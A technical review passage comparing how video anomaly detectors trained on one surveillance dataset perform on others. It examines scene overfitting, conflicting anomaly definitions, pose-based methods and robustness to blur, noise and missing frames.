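The distance is large if the features differ from the mean in a direction in which normal frames rarely vary. On the three datasets other than ShanghaiTech, the mean AUC fell from 0.704 to 0.497 with this rule and from 0.707 to 0.505 with nearest neighbours. The scoring rule therefore made almost no difference. Both rules used the same features, so the check does not show whether other features would transfer better.

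The false-alarm figures are consistent with the AUCs. At a threshold that catches 90% of anomalous frames, a detector that guesses at random also flags 90% of normal frames, or 32,400 an hour at 10 frames a second. Rashidi's cross-dataset figure, the average of the four encoders' medians, was about the same, at 32,456. The same-dataset figure was 26,406, or 73% of normal frames, so these detectors were barely usable even when tested on the dataset they were trained on.

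### How far the audit reaches

An encoder that reduces a whole frame to one list of numbers mostly captures the background, which fills most of the frame. A cyclist at the far end of a walkway occupies a small part of a 224-pixel picture. The method also processes each frame separately, so it has no direct information about speed or direction. Such a detector probably depends on the scene it was trained on, and its failure in other scenes is weak evidence about detectors that follow movement or individual people.

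Rashidi's detectors are a weak baseline. When trained and tested on Avenue, they scored between 0.603 and 0.625, whereas published detectors trained only on normal footage have scored above 0.85. Rashidi deliberately chose a simple method to isolate the effect of changing scenes, and lists trained prediction and reconstruction networks as the next thing to test.

Rashidi computed the confidence intervals by drawing test frames at random 1,000 times and recalculating the AUC each time. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and Ped2's 2,010 test frames come from 12 clips by one camera, so the intervals show only how stable the result is for those clips. Estimating how much it would vary over new cameras would require resampling scenes, and the four datasets have only 16 scenes in total, 13 of them in ShanghaiTech.

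### Detectors that predict the next frame

Older work on trained detectors produced very different results for some of the same dataset pairs. In *Cross-Domain Video Anomaly Detection without Target Domain Adaptation*, Aich, Peng and Roy-Chowdhury (2022) present zxVAD, a detector that receives no footage from the new site before testing. One network takes four frames and predicts the fifth. During training, a second network learns to tell those predictions from normal frames with foreign objects pasted into them, which makes the first network learn how normal frames differ from abnormal ones. The table compares zxVAD with two earlier detectors, rGAN and MPN.

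| Detector | Trained on | AUC on Ped1 | AUC on Ped2 | AUC on Avenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rGAN | ShanghaiTech | 73.10% | 81.95% | 71.43% |
| MPN | ShanghaiTech | 74.45% | 90.17% | 74.06% |
| zxVAD | ShanghaiTech | 76.14% | 95.78% | 82.28% |
| zxVAD | UCF-Crime | 78.61% | 91.65% | 81.11% |
| zxVAD | Jester (hand gestures) | 78.12% | 91.23% | 78.06% |

A detector can score well above chance on a dataset it was not trained on. When trained on the test dataset's own footage, zxVAD scored 96.95% on Ped2 and 83.8% on Avenue. When trained on ShanghaiTech instead, it scored less than two points lower on each. Rashidi's detectors, also trained on ShanghaiTech, scored between 45% and 71% on Ped2 and between 49% and 59% on Avenue.

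The Jester result suggests why the loss was so small. A network that had only seen people making hand gestures still scored 91% on Ped2. A bicycle or cart moves further between frames than a pedestrian, so it is probably harder to predict, whatever footage the network was trained on. If so, Ped2 hardly tests whether a network has learned what is normal on a walkway.

Aich and colleagues also rescaled the prediction errors within each test video, which a live system cannot do, and they note that this affects the scores. The 95.78% therefore shows only that zxVAD still ranks the frames within a clip well in a new place. Rashidi does not describe rescaling, so it may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Aich and colleagues considered the Ped1 and Ped2 training sets too small, so they did not test the harder direction, training on a small single-camera dataset and testing on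 a varied one.

### Weakly supervised detectors

Labelled anomalies might make a detector less dependent on its scene. Chen, Nan and colleagues tested this in *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (July 2026) with seven weakly supervised detectors, training each on ShanghaiTech or UCF-Crime and testing it on both. Their own detector, SESAD, makes several versions of each clip's features and weights them according to the scene and the movement.

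| Detector | ShanghaiTech to ShanghaiTech | UCF-Crime to ShanghaiTech | UCF-Crime to UCF-Crime | ShanghaiTech to UCF-Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMIL | 80.95% | 45.32% | 81.84% | 40.64% |
| RTFM | 95.31% | 54.21% | 83.30% | 45.04% |
| UR-DMU | 93.10% | 54.59% | 85.30% | 37.87% |
| RTFM-BERT | 96.50% | 48.08% | 82.01% | 45.23% |
| IFS-VAD | 97.95% | 49.20% | 85.97% | 54.48% |
| Fed-WSVAD | 97.35% | 52.66% | 82.56% | 55.28% |
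| SESAD | 97.99% | 55.90% | 88.46% | 56.12% |

SESAD had the best result in every column, but it reached only about 56% when trained on either dataset and tested on the other. Its average precision on UCF-Crime was 9.96% after training on ShanghaiTech, compared with 31.21% after training on UCF-Crime. Random guessing would score about 7.6% on UCF-Crime, the share of its frames that are anomalous. Chen and colleagues' cross-dataset results are an improvement over detectors that do not work at all in the new setting, though they present the results as a sign of robustness.

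Detectors transfer much better between other pairs of datasets. In *Cross-Domain Learning for Video Anomaly Detection with Limited Supervision* (2024), Jain, Dabouei and Xu chose UCF-Crime and XD-Violence because the two datasets define anomalies in similar ways. Three annotators first relabelled the UCF-Crime test videos, counting the lead-up to an event and its aftermath as anomalous, which raised the share of anomalous frames from 7.58% to 16.55%. On the new labels, the detector RTFM scored 86.47% after training on UCF-Crime and 70.46% after training on XD-Violence. Despite this large drop, it still ranked frames far better than chance.

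Training on UCF-Crime and testing on XD-Violence was harder than the reverse. RTFM's published average precision on XD-Violence is 77.81% when it is trained on that dataset, but Jain and colleagues got 37.30% after training it on UCF-Crime. XD-Violence includes films and other edited video, which may explain part of the drop.

To reduce the gap, they added unlabelled video from a third source to the training data. Two models, using different ready-made features, score the new videos, and training gives more weight to segments that the two models represent in similar ways. Adding 11,000 general videos of human actions improved their XD-Violence-trained detector from 76.39% to 88.50% on the relabelled UCF-Crime test. The same detector trained on UCF-Crime, without extra video, scored 89.96%, so the general footage closed nearly all of the gap without any video from the target dataset. When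 the detector was trained on UCF-Crime and tested on XD-Violence, extra video raised average precision from 58.13% to 65.14%. That gain may be slightly overstated, because they chose the number of extra videos based on results on XD-Violence.

### When datasets disagree about what is anomalous

*Towards Multi-Domain Learning for Generalizable Video Anomaly Detection* (Cho, Kim and colleagues) argues that conflicting definitions of an anomaly cause much of the drop in performance. Its example is a pedestrian on the road, which is normal in UCF-Crime but anomalous in the Traffic Anomaly Dataset (TAD). A detector trained on one dataset and tested on the other will be marked wrong for classifying the pedestrian the way its training data did.

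Researchers trained the same weakly supervised detector separately on each of six datasets, cut to equal size, and tested each trained version on all six. The datasets were UCF-Crime, XD-Violence, ShanghaiTech, TAD, UBI-Fights (videos of fights) and LAD (varied surveillance video). The mean AUC was 86.52% when the training and test data came from the same dataset and 61.43% when they came from different ones.

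The mean cross-dataset score was about 69% among UCF-Crime, XD-Violence, LAD and UBI-Fights, which share events such as fighting. The detector trained on UBI-Fights scored 74.11% on UCF-Crime, less than four points below the one trained on UCF-Crime itself. The mean was about 52% for pairs that include ShanghaiTech, where the anomalies include skateboards, running and jumping. The lowest scores in the matrix, just under 42%, came from training on ShanghaiTech and testing on TAD, and from the reverse.

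If the datasets' definitions conflict, merging them should worsen results, and to some extent it did. Cho and colleagues trained one network on all six datasets, and its AUC on UBI-Fights was 85.76%, against 92.62% for the network trained on UBI-Fights alone. They then gave the network a separate output, or head, for each dataset, so that each training video adjusted only its own dataset's head and the layers shared by all the datasets. The AUC on UBI-Fights rose to 93.06%, and the average over the six test sets was 86.79%, about the same as for six separate networks.

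This shows that one network can learn six definitions of an anomaly, provided someone specifies which definition applies. For an unfamiliar dataset, the method uses the highest score from any head. On the railway platform, the network would therefore alert staff to anything labelled anomalous in at least one of the six datasets, including running, which is ordinary on a platform.

### Training on many kinds of place

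Another approach is to make the training footage more varied. MSAD, a dataset by Zhu and colleagues, has one protocol for detectors that learn from normal footage and another for weakly supervised detectors. Both protocols use the same 14 scenarios for training and testing, so testing a detector on an entirely new kind of place requires another dataset.

For these tests, Zhu and colleagues used detectors trained to adapt to new places. Each round of training draws seven scenarios, with one camera from each and ten short runs of frames per camera. The network adapts to some of this footage and then predicts other frames from the same places. For each new video, it adapts on the first few frames and the test uses the rest. The results therefore describe a system that has had a small amount of calibration at the new site.

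The most informative comparison keeps the method fixed and changes the training footage. FSAD, an earlier detector of this type, was trained on either seven ShanghaiTech cameras or MSAD, then tested on five other ShanghaiTech cameras. Its mean AUC over those five was 53.9% after training on ShanghaiTech and 62.7% after training on MSAD, so varied footage helped more than footage from the same campus. The benefit differed between cameras, with AUC rising from 26.51% to 64.39% on one and falling from 78.36% to 70.26% on another. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to ShanghaiTech's treatment of biking and driving as anomalies.

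They also tested four weakly supervised detectors without adaptation. Training on MSAD instead of UCF-Crime raised the AUC of all four on Avenue, from 43–51% to 57–65%. On Ped2, three improved and one got slightly worse. On ShanghaiTech, three got worse, and none scored above 50%.

In the opposite direction, three detectors scored between 61.8% and 74.3% on MSAD after training on UCF-Crime, compared with 85% or more after training on MSAD. The loss varied greatly with the type of event. For fires, the three scored only 21.6–36.2% after training on UCF-Crime and 61.2–86.0% after training on MSAD. For vandalism, a UCF-Crime class, they scored 80.7–91.6% after training on UCF-Crime, almost as high as after training on MSAD. Fighting is also a UCF-Crime class, but RTFM's score for it was 68.5% after training on UCF-Crime and 89.6% after training on MSAD. Training on a type of event evidently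 isn't enough if the event happens in a different sort of place or looks different on camera.

### Body poses instead of pixels

Nearly every detector so far did poorly when it was trained on another dataset and tested on ShanghaiTech. The clearest exception is VQ-VAD, which Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues published in August 2026. Other software finds each person in the video and marks 18 points on the body, such as elbows and knees, and VQ-VAD receives only the positions of those points over time.

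The network learns a codebook of 1,024 short movement patterns and rebuilds each person's movements from them. Because the codebook comes from normal movement, abnormal movement should be hard to rebuild. The error in rebuilding a person's movements is that person's anomaly score, and each frame takes the highest score of anyone in it.

VQ-VAD scored 80.55% on ShanghaiTech when trained on that dataset. Rashvand and colleagues also trained it on the CMU Panoptic dataset, which contains recordings of people in a motion-capture studio and no surveillance footage. It still scored 75.09% on ShanghaiTech, a loss of 5.5 points. On HuVAD, a dataset from seven cameras, the score fell further, from 65.33% to 57.40%.

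Body poses may carry over better because they leave out much of what changes between sites, such as the floor, the lighting and people's clothes. Bodies also have the same joints everywhere, so walking through a studio produces similar pose sequences to walking across a campus. A network that works from pixels has to learn to ignore the background, and it may never do so if its training footage shows only a few backgrounds.

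Estimating pose from images has its own weaknesses. A camera mounted high on a wall flattens the body differently from one at head height, and a crowd hides people's legs. A fire, an abandoned suitcase or an empty moving car has no pose, and a cyclist is detectable only through the rider's posture and speed, so a pose-based detector suits falls and fights better than a general list of incidents.

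The loss from training on a different dataset can also be small because the detector scores poorly even when trained on the dataset it is tested on. On NWPU Campus, VQ-VAD scored 61.72% after training there, 61.81% after training on ShanghaiTech and 61.54% after training on the studio data. All the pose-based detectors that Rashvand and colleagues list for NWPU Campus scored between 61% and 63%. VQ-VAD lost nothing when trained on ShanghaiTech instead, but a detector with a score this low would be of little use to an operator.

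### Whether the best detector stays the best

The product with the highest benchmark score may also be the best at a new site, even if every product does worse there. This would help a buyer who cannot test them all, and research on image classification gives it some support. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and unfamiliar data and found that the two accuracies usually rose together, close to a straight line. The tests included photographs of wildlife from new camera locations. The relationship was weaker in some cases, such as classifying tissue samples from another hospital.

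In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney and colleagues later reported real datasets on which models with higher in-distribution performance did worse out of distribution. They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases because of the models those studies compared. A reversal can happen if the training data contain a shortcut that fails on other datasets, as in scene overfitting. The models that rely most on the shortcut then score highest on test data from the original dataset and lowest on data from the others.

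The video studies contain enough results for a rough check of whether detectors rank in the same order on a new dataset as on the training dataset. The table below gives Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from the published figures. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is exactly reversed and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Study | Compared | Trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation |
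|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 7 detectors | ShanghaiTech | UCF-Crime | 0.93 |
| Chen and colleagues | 7 detectors | UCF-Crime | ShanghaiTech | 0.79 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4 detectors | MSAD | Avenue | 1.00 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4 detectors | MSAD | Ped2 | 0.00 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4 detectors | MSAD | ShanghaiTech | −0.20 |
| Jain and colleagues | 9 detectors | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | −0.35 |
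| Jain and colleagues | 6 detectors | XD-Violence | UCF-Crime, relabelled | −0.94 |
| Aich and colleagues | 3 detectors | ShanghaiTech | Ped1, Ped2 and Avenue | −1.00 on each |
| Rashidi | 4 encoders | Mean of four datasets | Mean of the other datasets | −1.00 |

The detectors' ranking sometimes holds on the new dataset and sometimes reverses. Each row compares too few detectors for any single figure to mean much, and several comparisons come from people presenting a new detector, who have a reason to choose tests that it wins. Chen and colleagues' figures produce positive correlations, but the detectors scored only between 38% and 56% on the new dataset, too low for even the best one to be useful.

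The reversal in Jain and colleagues' results is harder to dismiss. They trained five earlier detectors on XD-Violence, and the detectors' ranking on UCF-Crime was the exact reverse of their ranking on XD-Violence. DeepMIL, the oldest and simplest, ranked last on XD-Violence and first on UCF-Crime. CLIP-TSA's result looks doubtful, because it scored only 73.20% on the relabelled test even after training on UCF-Crime itself, whereas Liu and colleagues got an average of 0.913 for it over four sets of labels. The other four detectors are still in reverse order. Jain and colleagues think their own detector transfers well because its simple design overfits less, and DeepMIL's result fits that explanation.

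In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, DeepMIL was last or second to last on the new dataset. They list it as using features from C3D, an older network, while Jain and colleagues gave it features from the newer I3D. The ready-made network that supplies the features may therefore matter as much as the detector itself.

Results for the same detector also vary between laboratories. For RTFM trained on UCF-Crime and tested on ShanghaiTech, Chen and colleagues report 54.21% and Zhu and colleagues 42.62%. For MPN trained on ShanghaiTech and tested on Ped2, the published figure is 90.17%, but Aich and colleagues got 84.73% using its public code. These gaps are larger than most of those between competing detectors. A buyer can use a benchmark to rule out products that fail on footage like their training data, but footage from unfamiliar places is a better basis for choosing among the rest.

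### What changes along with the scene

A cross-dataset score reflects the combined effect of differences in cameras, event lists, annotators' habits and the share of anomalous frames. The results Cho and colleagues use to illustrate conflicting definitions show how hard these effects are to separate. They trained detectors on five full-size datasets, tested them on UCF-Crime and observed that the AUC fell as the number of conflicting event types rose. They had also measured how far apart the datasets' normal footage was, using earth mover's distance, the least total change needed to turn one collection of features into another.

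| Trained on | AUC on UCF-Crime | Distance of normal footage from UCF-Crime |
|---|---|---|
| UBI-Fights | 74.79% | 5.87 |
| XD-Violence | 68.38% | 7.90 |
| LAD | 59.60% | 8.45 |
| ShanghaiTech | 55.75% | 9.32 |
| TAD | 50.83% | 9.76 |

The five datasets rank in the same order by visual distance as by AUC. Unfamiliar scenery would therefore explain these results just as well as conflicting definitions do.

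A simple calculation shows how much damage definitions could do by themselves. AUC is an average over the anomalous frames. Suppose that a share c of them show events that the training data treated as normal, and that the detector ranks these frames no differently from ordinary normal ones. If its AUC on the remaining anomalous frames is a, then:

AUC = (1 − c) · a + c · 0.5

With a = 0.95 and c = 0.6, the result is 0.68. None of this 27-point drop would come from mistakes under the detector's own training labels. The drop doesn't matter if the new site uses the training definition. If the site uses the test set's definition, more footage of normal activity from other places won't recover the lost points.

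Average precision is a further complication because it depends on the proportion of positive examples. When Jain and colleagues relabelled UCF-Crime, the average precision of random guessing rose from about 7.6% to 16.6%, although the videos were the same.

Cross-dataset tests are a good way to catch detectors that depend on their training scenes, but an installer can't tell from a low score what to fix. Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes one condition and keeps the others fixed, for example by splitting a single dataset differently or generating the same event in several scenes.

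## Experiments that change one thing at a time

A controlled test runs one detector on two sets of footage that differ in one respect, such as the place, the type of event or the sharpness of the picture. A difference between the two scores then has one likely cause, whereas swapping whole datasets changes several things at once. If the walkway detector works on ordinary walkway footage but fails on a darkened copy of it, the darkness caused the failure, and adding a lamp might help.

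A controlled test doesn't predict the score at a new site, where several conditions change together and their effects may not add up. A detector might work in dim light alone or at a steep camera angle alone, but fail when the two are combined.

### Swapping the normal and anomalous scenes

Liu and colleagues used this kind of test to look for scene overfitting. ShanghaiTech has 13 scenes with both normal and anomalous videos, so they could choose which label each scene would have in training. Their training set contained only normal videos from scenes 1 to 6 and only anomalous videos from scenes 7 to 10. This imitates web collections such as UCF-Crime, where the same place rarely appears with both labels. They trained the weakly supervised detector PEL on this set and tested it twice, with an alert threshold of 0.5.

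| Footage | Normal videos from | Anomalous videos from | AUC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Scenes 1–6 | Scenes 7–10 | – | – |
| Test on new scenes | Scenes 11–13 | Scenes 11–13 | 94.55% | 0.38% |
| Test on swapped scenes | Scenes 7–10 | Scenes 1–6 | 16.35% | 44.10% |

PEL had evidently learned something about behaviour, because the three new scenes contain both kinds of video and the place is a poor predictor of which kind a video is. But in scenes PEL was trained on, the place influenced its output more than the behaviour did. The usual test would have missed this because it uses new scenes.

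Suppose a detector ignored behaviour and gave a score of 1 to every frame from scenes 7 to 10 and 0 to every frame from scenes 1 to 6. In the swapped test, all the anomalous frames would score 0, which is lower than every frame of the normal videos and equal to the normal frames before and after each event. If those tied frames made up a share q of all normal frames, the AUC would be q/2. With q at one third, the AUC would be 0.17, about the same as PEL's.

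This is a worst case. The place always indicated the correct answer during training and always indicated the wrong one in the test, which is unlikely at a real site. PEL also trained on only ten scenes, few enough for a network to memorise easily. The result shows how badly scene overfitting can affect a detector, but not how often it does so in use.

That depends on how many cameras show a place like one that appeared in the training data only with anomalies. If one camera in 100 did, and the two false-positive rates above applied, the average rate would rise from 0.38% to 0.82%. That average would hide the one camera that flags 44% of its normal frames while the other 99 work normally.

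### Generating normal videos of places where something went wrong

Ten scenes are few, so Liu and colleagues next tested whether the problem persists when the training footage shows many more places. The videos in UCF-Crime and MSAD come from the web, so they couldn't film ordinary life in the places shown and generated that footage instead.

They first chose one still frame, or keyframe, from each of a sample of anomalous training videos. The keyframe had to show the place without the anomaly, without motion blur and with few visible watermarks. An image-to-video model then used the keyframe and a handwritten prompt to generate a clip of something ordinary. A second clip continued from the last frame of the first. People checked every video, regenerated the poor ones and dropped any keyframe that kept producing visible faults. In one result, a cleaner walks around a place where the original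 video showed an explosion. In another, a corgi enters a room where there had been a fire.

These hard normal videos show normal activity in scenes that the detector saw only with anomalies during training. UCF-HN has 100 of them, each about 15 seconds long, from 84 keyframes. MSAD-HN has 67, each about 10 seconds long. Since the videos contain no anomalies, every flagged frame is a false positive. The table gives false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.5 for detectors trained on UCF-Crime and tested on UCF-HN, or trained on MSAD and tested on MSAD-HN.

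| Detector | UCF-Crime test | UCF-HN | MSAD test | MSAD-HN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-TSA | 0.055 | 1.000 | – | – |
| RTFM | 0.129 | 0.823 | 0.050 | 0.236 |
| PEL | 0.005 | 0.562 | 0.001 | 0.145 |
| VadCLIP | 0.024 | 0.442 | 0.077 | 0.866 |
| MGFN | 0.033 | 0.300 | 0.565 | 1.000 |
| UR-DMU, one label per video | 0.011 | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.700 |
| UR-DMU, one marked moment per event | 0.016 | 0.219 | – | – |
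| UR-DMU, fully supervised | 0.005 | 0.136 | – | – |

The rate rose in every case, by an average of 42 percentage points. PEL's rate on UCF-HN was more than 100 times its rate on the ordinary test. The ordinary test also poorly predicted which detector would do best. PEL and the fully supervised UR-DMU both had a rate of 0.005 on it, but PEL flagged four times as many frames on UCF-HN. However, PEL had the lowest rate of any detector on MSAD-HN, so the order also depends on the training data.

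CLIP-TSA flagged every frame of UCF-HN, even at a threshold of 0.8. A result that extreme may have a cause other than the location. Clip length could matter, for example, because the clips are much shorter than most UCF-Crime videos and some detectors compare segments across a whole video before scoring them.

The three versions of UR-DMU show the effect of more detailed labels. In full supervision, the labels mark when the event starts and ends, so the network also learns that the same place is normal before and after. At a threshold of 0.5 the benefit was small, and with only 84 source videos a difference of four points could easily be chance. At 0.8 the benefit was much clearer, with rates of 0.171 for one label per video, 0.129 for one marked moment and 0.000 for full supervision.

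UCF-HN and MSAD-HN can't show whether a detector also misses events in places it associates with normal footage, because Liu and colleagues generated only normal videos. Violent or complicated actions were too difficult for the video models to generate.

### Whether the detectors react to the place or to the generator

Generated video can flicker, blur small objects or make people move oddly. A detector might flag those faults and not the place at all.

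Liu and colleagues checked realism by eye and with two measures, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for single frames and Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) for moving video. Both compare the features that a network extracts from two collections, and a lower value means the collections are more alike. Compared with real surveillance videos, UCF-HN had an FID of 149.5 and an FVD of 530.2, MSAD-HN had 140.4 and 461.0, and the animated dataset UBnormal had 202.6 and 698.0.

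The generated videos are therefore closer to real surveillance video than 3D animation is, but that is a low standard. Liu and colleagues don't compare two collections of real surveillance video, which would show how much such collections normally differ. Overall similarity also doesn't show how a particular detector reacts to the remaining differences.

A better control, which Liu and colleagues do not report, would use the same video model to generate clips from keyframes of *normal* training videos. If the detectors flagged those clips just as often, the cause would be the generator. If they rarely flagged them, the cause would have to be something carried over from the anomalous videos.

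Two other results suggest that the location causes the failure. The same failure occurred with the swapped ShanghaiTech scenes, which used only real footage. The fully supervised UR-DMU flagged nothing on UCF-HN at the higher threshold, so generated video doesn't always get high scores. Scene overfitting is probably real, but the rates in the table may overstate it. The keyframe also carries over the original recording's colours and camera angle, so a detector could be responding to the look of the recording as much as to the petrol station or shop.

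Researchers found this shortcut earlier in action recognition, where a network classifies what people are doing in a clip. He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016), in *Human Action Recognition without Human*, blacked out the middle of each frame, where the person usually is. The network could still use the background to classify the action far more often than chance. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, tried to remove the shortcut during training by penalising a network if its features contained information about the type of scene, or if it could confidently classify the action after they had masked the people. Many behaviour detectors use features from action-recognition networks such as I3D, so information about the place may already be prominent in those features before anyone trains the detector.

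### Events missing from the training footage

A station can't collect examples of everything that might go wrong, so a detector should respond to types of event it has never seen. Acsintoae, Florescu and colleagues (2021) used animated videos to test this in *UBnormal*. They put 6 types of anomaly in the training set, 4 others in the validation set and another 12 in the test set. The training types are falling, dancing, crawling, stumbling, walking while injured and running while injured. The test types include seizures, jumping, fire, smoke and car crashes. People and vehicles appear in both normal and anomalous videos, so a detector can't succeed just by flagging every car.

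The table gives results for three methods. The first is a detector by Georgescu and colleagues that learns from normal footage and artificial anomalies. The second is the same detector with UBnormal's training anomalies added. The third is TimeSformer, an action-recognition network that Acsintoae and colleagues retrained to separate normal from abnormal actions.

| Detector | Validation, micro AUC | Test, micro AUC | Test, macro AUC |
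|---|---|---|---|
| Georgescu and colleagues | 58.5% | 59.3% | 84.9% |
| The same, with training anomalies | 68.2% | 61.3% | 85.6% |
| TimeSformer | 86.1% | 68.5% | 80.3% |

New event types can't fully explain these low scores. The first detector had a micro AUC of 92.3% on Avenue and 98.7% on Ped2, where it had also never seen a real anomaly in training, so UBnormal must be harder for it in some other way. The detector's macro AUC of 84.9% on UBnormal suggests that it ranks frames fairly well within a video, but that its scores aren't comparable between videos.

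For the other two methods, the validation and test sets both contain only unseen types, yet TimeSformer scored almost 18 points higher on validation. Part of that difference may arise because the validation types are more like the training types. All the training types involve people moving in unusual ways, as do fighting and turning in circles, which are in the validation set. Half of the test types, such as smoke or a car outside its lane, do not. Similarly, adding the training anomalies to the first detector raised its score by 9.7 points on validation but only 2.0 on the test.

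UBnormal has no matching test set with the six event types used in training, so nobody can calculate how many points a detector loses because an event is new. A tester could measure this by training the detector twice, for example once with fights and once without, and testing both versions on the same videos of fights.

The weakly supervised method by Sultani and colleagues scored 50.3%, about chance level, on the UBnormal test even after training on the dataset. That score alone doesn't show that the method fails specifically on new events, because it may not have learned to detect the events in its training data either.

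### Events that are anomalous only in some places

A detector that ignored the place would have done better in the swapped-scene test, but it couldn't apply rules that depend on the place. In the NWPU Campus dataset, for example, turning left is an anomaly only where a sign forbids it, and cycling is an anomaly only on a footpath.

In *A New Comprehensive Benchmark for Semi-supervised Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured how much information about the place helps their detector, which predicts the next image of each person or vehicle. The detector can also take in an image of the background with the moving objects masked out, which should make movements that don't suit the place harder to predict. They switched this background input on and off and kept the rest of the detector the same.

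| Test | AUC without the background | AUC with the background |
|---|---|---|
| NWPU Campus | 65.8% | 68.2% |
| ShanghaiTech variant where cycling is an anomaly only in some scenes | 70.4% | 82.7% |

The gain was much larger on the ShanghaiTech variant, which was built around one rule that depends on the place. Many of the events labelled as anomalies in NWPU Campus, such as stealing, are anomalous everywhere.

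The part of the network that recognises the background first learned to distinguish the dataset's own scenes. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can learn local rules for cameras in its training data. At an unfamiliar station, someone would have to collect new examples of what people normally do in front of each background. *A Unified Score Matching Paradigm for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (2026) describes a newer detector that also takes the scene's category as an input, which raises the same difficulty.

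Cao and colleagues also built a useful control into the filming. Volunteers who acted out an anomaly often performed a similar normal action. For instance, one person climbs a fence in one clip and walks up to it and leaves in another. A detector that reacts to the volunteer's face or clothes, or to the fence itself, would wrongly flag the normal clip as well.

*Beyond Isolated Entities* (2026) avoids rules that depend on the place by using a hand-picked part of the NWPU Campus test set, with events such as climbing, fighting and chasing. This is a reasonable way to study behaviour by itself, but, as the paper acknowledges, the score isn't comparable with scores on the full test set.

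A rule can also depend on where a person is within one camera's view. In Street Scene, Ramachandra and Jones recorded a two-lane street over two summers and marked 205 unstaged events of 17 types, of which 61 were jaywalking. A jaywalker may look and move exactly like a person on the sidewalk.

In *Detecting Contextual Anomalies by Discovering Consistent Spatial Regions*, Yang and Radke used a toy experiment to explain why many detectors struggle to notice familiar objects in the wrong place. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on pictures in which red squares appeared only in the upper left and blue circles only in the lower half. They then moved the shapes outside those regions, and the network still rebuilt the pictures perfectly. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, so once it can rebuild a red square in one corner, it can do so in any other.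 Its reconstruction error therefore stays low even when the square is in the wrong place.

Yang and Radke's detector divides the picture into regions and learns which objects and movements are normal in each. It had an AUC of 99.0% on Ped2 and 81.3% on ShanghaiTech but only 67.0% on Street Scene. Those datasets differ in many ways, so it is more informative to compare ways of drawing the regions on Street Scene alone. The AUC was 59.3% when a ready-made network drew the regions by what the ground looked like, and 67.0% when the method drew them by how objects moved. Movement works better than appearance because opposite traffic lanes look the same but have different rules. A plain grid of 144 rectangles had an even higher AUC of 70.2%, but it was worse at locating the anomalies in the picture.

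Testers of scene dependence need to specify whether location should affect the detector's score. If staff want an alert for a fight anywhere in the station, the score should stay the same when the background changes. An alert for a person on the track depends on location, so the score should change a lot when the same person moves a metre from the platform edge onto the track.

### Blur, noise, bad light and missing frames

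Image disturbances allow the most exact comparison, because a tester can alter a video and keep the same events and labels. *RobustA* (AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on clean videos, then applied eight disturbances to the XD-Violence test videos. The table gives average precision (AP) for XDVioDet, a detector that uses video and sound. The last column is for video alone, as from a camera without a microphone.

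| Disturbance in every test video | AP with clean sound | AP without sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.36% | 69.17% |
| Shot noise | 70.99% | 65.44% |
| Brightness | 73.76% | 60.84% |
| Bit errors | 65.55% | 59.23% |
| Rain | 68.69% | 58.11% |
| Motion blur | 69.46% | 54.61% |
| Colour saturation | 65.23% | 54.16% |
| Fog | 58.70% | 50.25% |
| Contrast | 52.47% | 38.65% |

Altered contrast lowered the detector's score the most. Without sound, the score fell to 38.65%, while random scores get about 23% on this dataset. With sound, the score was only three points higher than the 49.50% the detector got with sound and no picture.

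Mixing all eight disturbances into the video, with the sound left clean, lowered the AP of all three detectors but did not change their ranking. HyperVD had the largest drop, from 85.60% to 73.28%. XDVioDet fell from 78.36% to 71.45% and RTFM from 77.66% to 70.43%.

AlMarri and colleagues also varied the share of videos disturbed by altered contrast. AP fell steadily, from 78.36% with no disturbed videos to 66.82% with half and 52.47% with all of them. The disturbance must have removed much of the information that separates violent frames from others. If it had only raised or lowered all the scores in a video, AP should have been lowest on a mixed test set, where many comparisons pair a clear frame with a disturbed one.

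Gupta and Tyagi (2025), in *Lightweight CNN–MIL Models for Cross-Domain Video Anomaly Detection*, tested two small weakly supervised detectors on four datasets. Without disturbances, the detectors' mean AUCs across the datasets were 83.8% and 85.8%.

| Disturbance | MobileNetV2 detector | ResNet-18 detector |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Brightness change | 77.9% | 79.3% |
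| Motion blur | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Part of the picture covered | 69.4% | 71.0% |

The losses range from about 5 points for compression to about 15 for a partly covered picture. These estimates are rough because the clean scores are for frames, while the paper lists AUC for whole segments as its robustness metric. The paper also gives two sizes for the same MobileNetV2 detector, so small differences in its tables deserve little weight.

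Noise harmed both of these detectors more than a brightness change did, but the reverse was true for XDVioDet without sound. A ranking of disturbances partly depends on how much noise the tester adds and how far they change the brightness, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the detectors have different weaknesses. For a particular site, it makes more sense to copy the compression settings and the worst blur from its own cameras.

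*FTDMamba* (2026) tests how noise strength affects a detector that predicts the next frame of drone footage, using two datasets, MUVAD and UIT-ADrone. Random noise with a standard deviation of 100, which is already a lot when pixel brightness normally runs from 0 to 255, lowered the AUC by only 1.3 and 1.5 points respectively. A standard deviation of 250 lowered it from 71.4% to 63.9% on MUVAD and from 70.7% to 63.6% on UIT-ADrone. The detector started only about 21 points above guessing, so the stronger noise removed about a third of that margin.

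The same paper simulated missing frames by turning a random share of the input frames black. With 30% of frames black, AUC fell to 66.5% on MUVAD and 68.3% on UIT-ADrone, and with half black it fell to 62.5% and 64.7%. On a bad connection, a real system would more often skip a frame or repeat the previous one. People would then seem to jump or freeze, which could affect a movement-based detector differently than black frames do.

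Noise in every frame probably raises the prediction errors of normal and anomalous frames alike, which would barely change the AUC. A disturbance test should therefore include the false-positive rate at the threshold chosen for clear footage.

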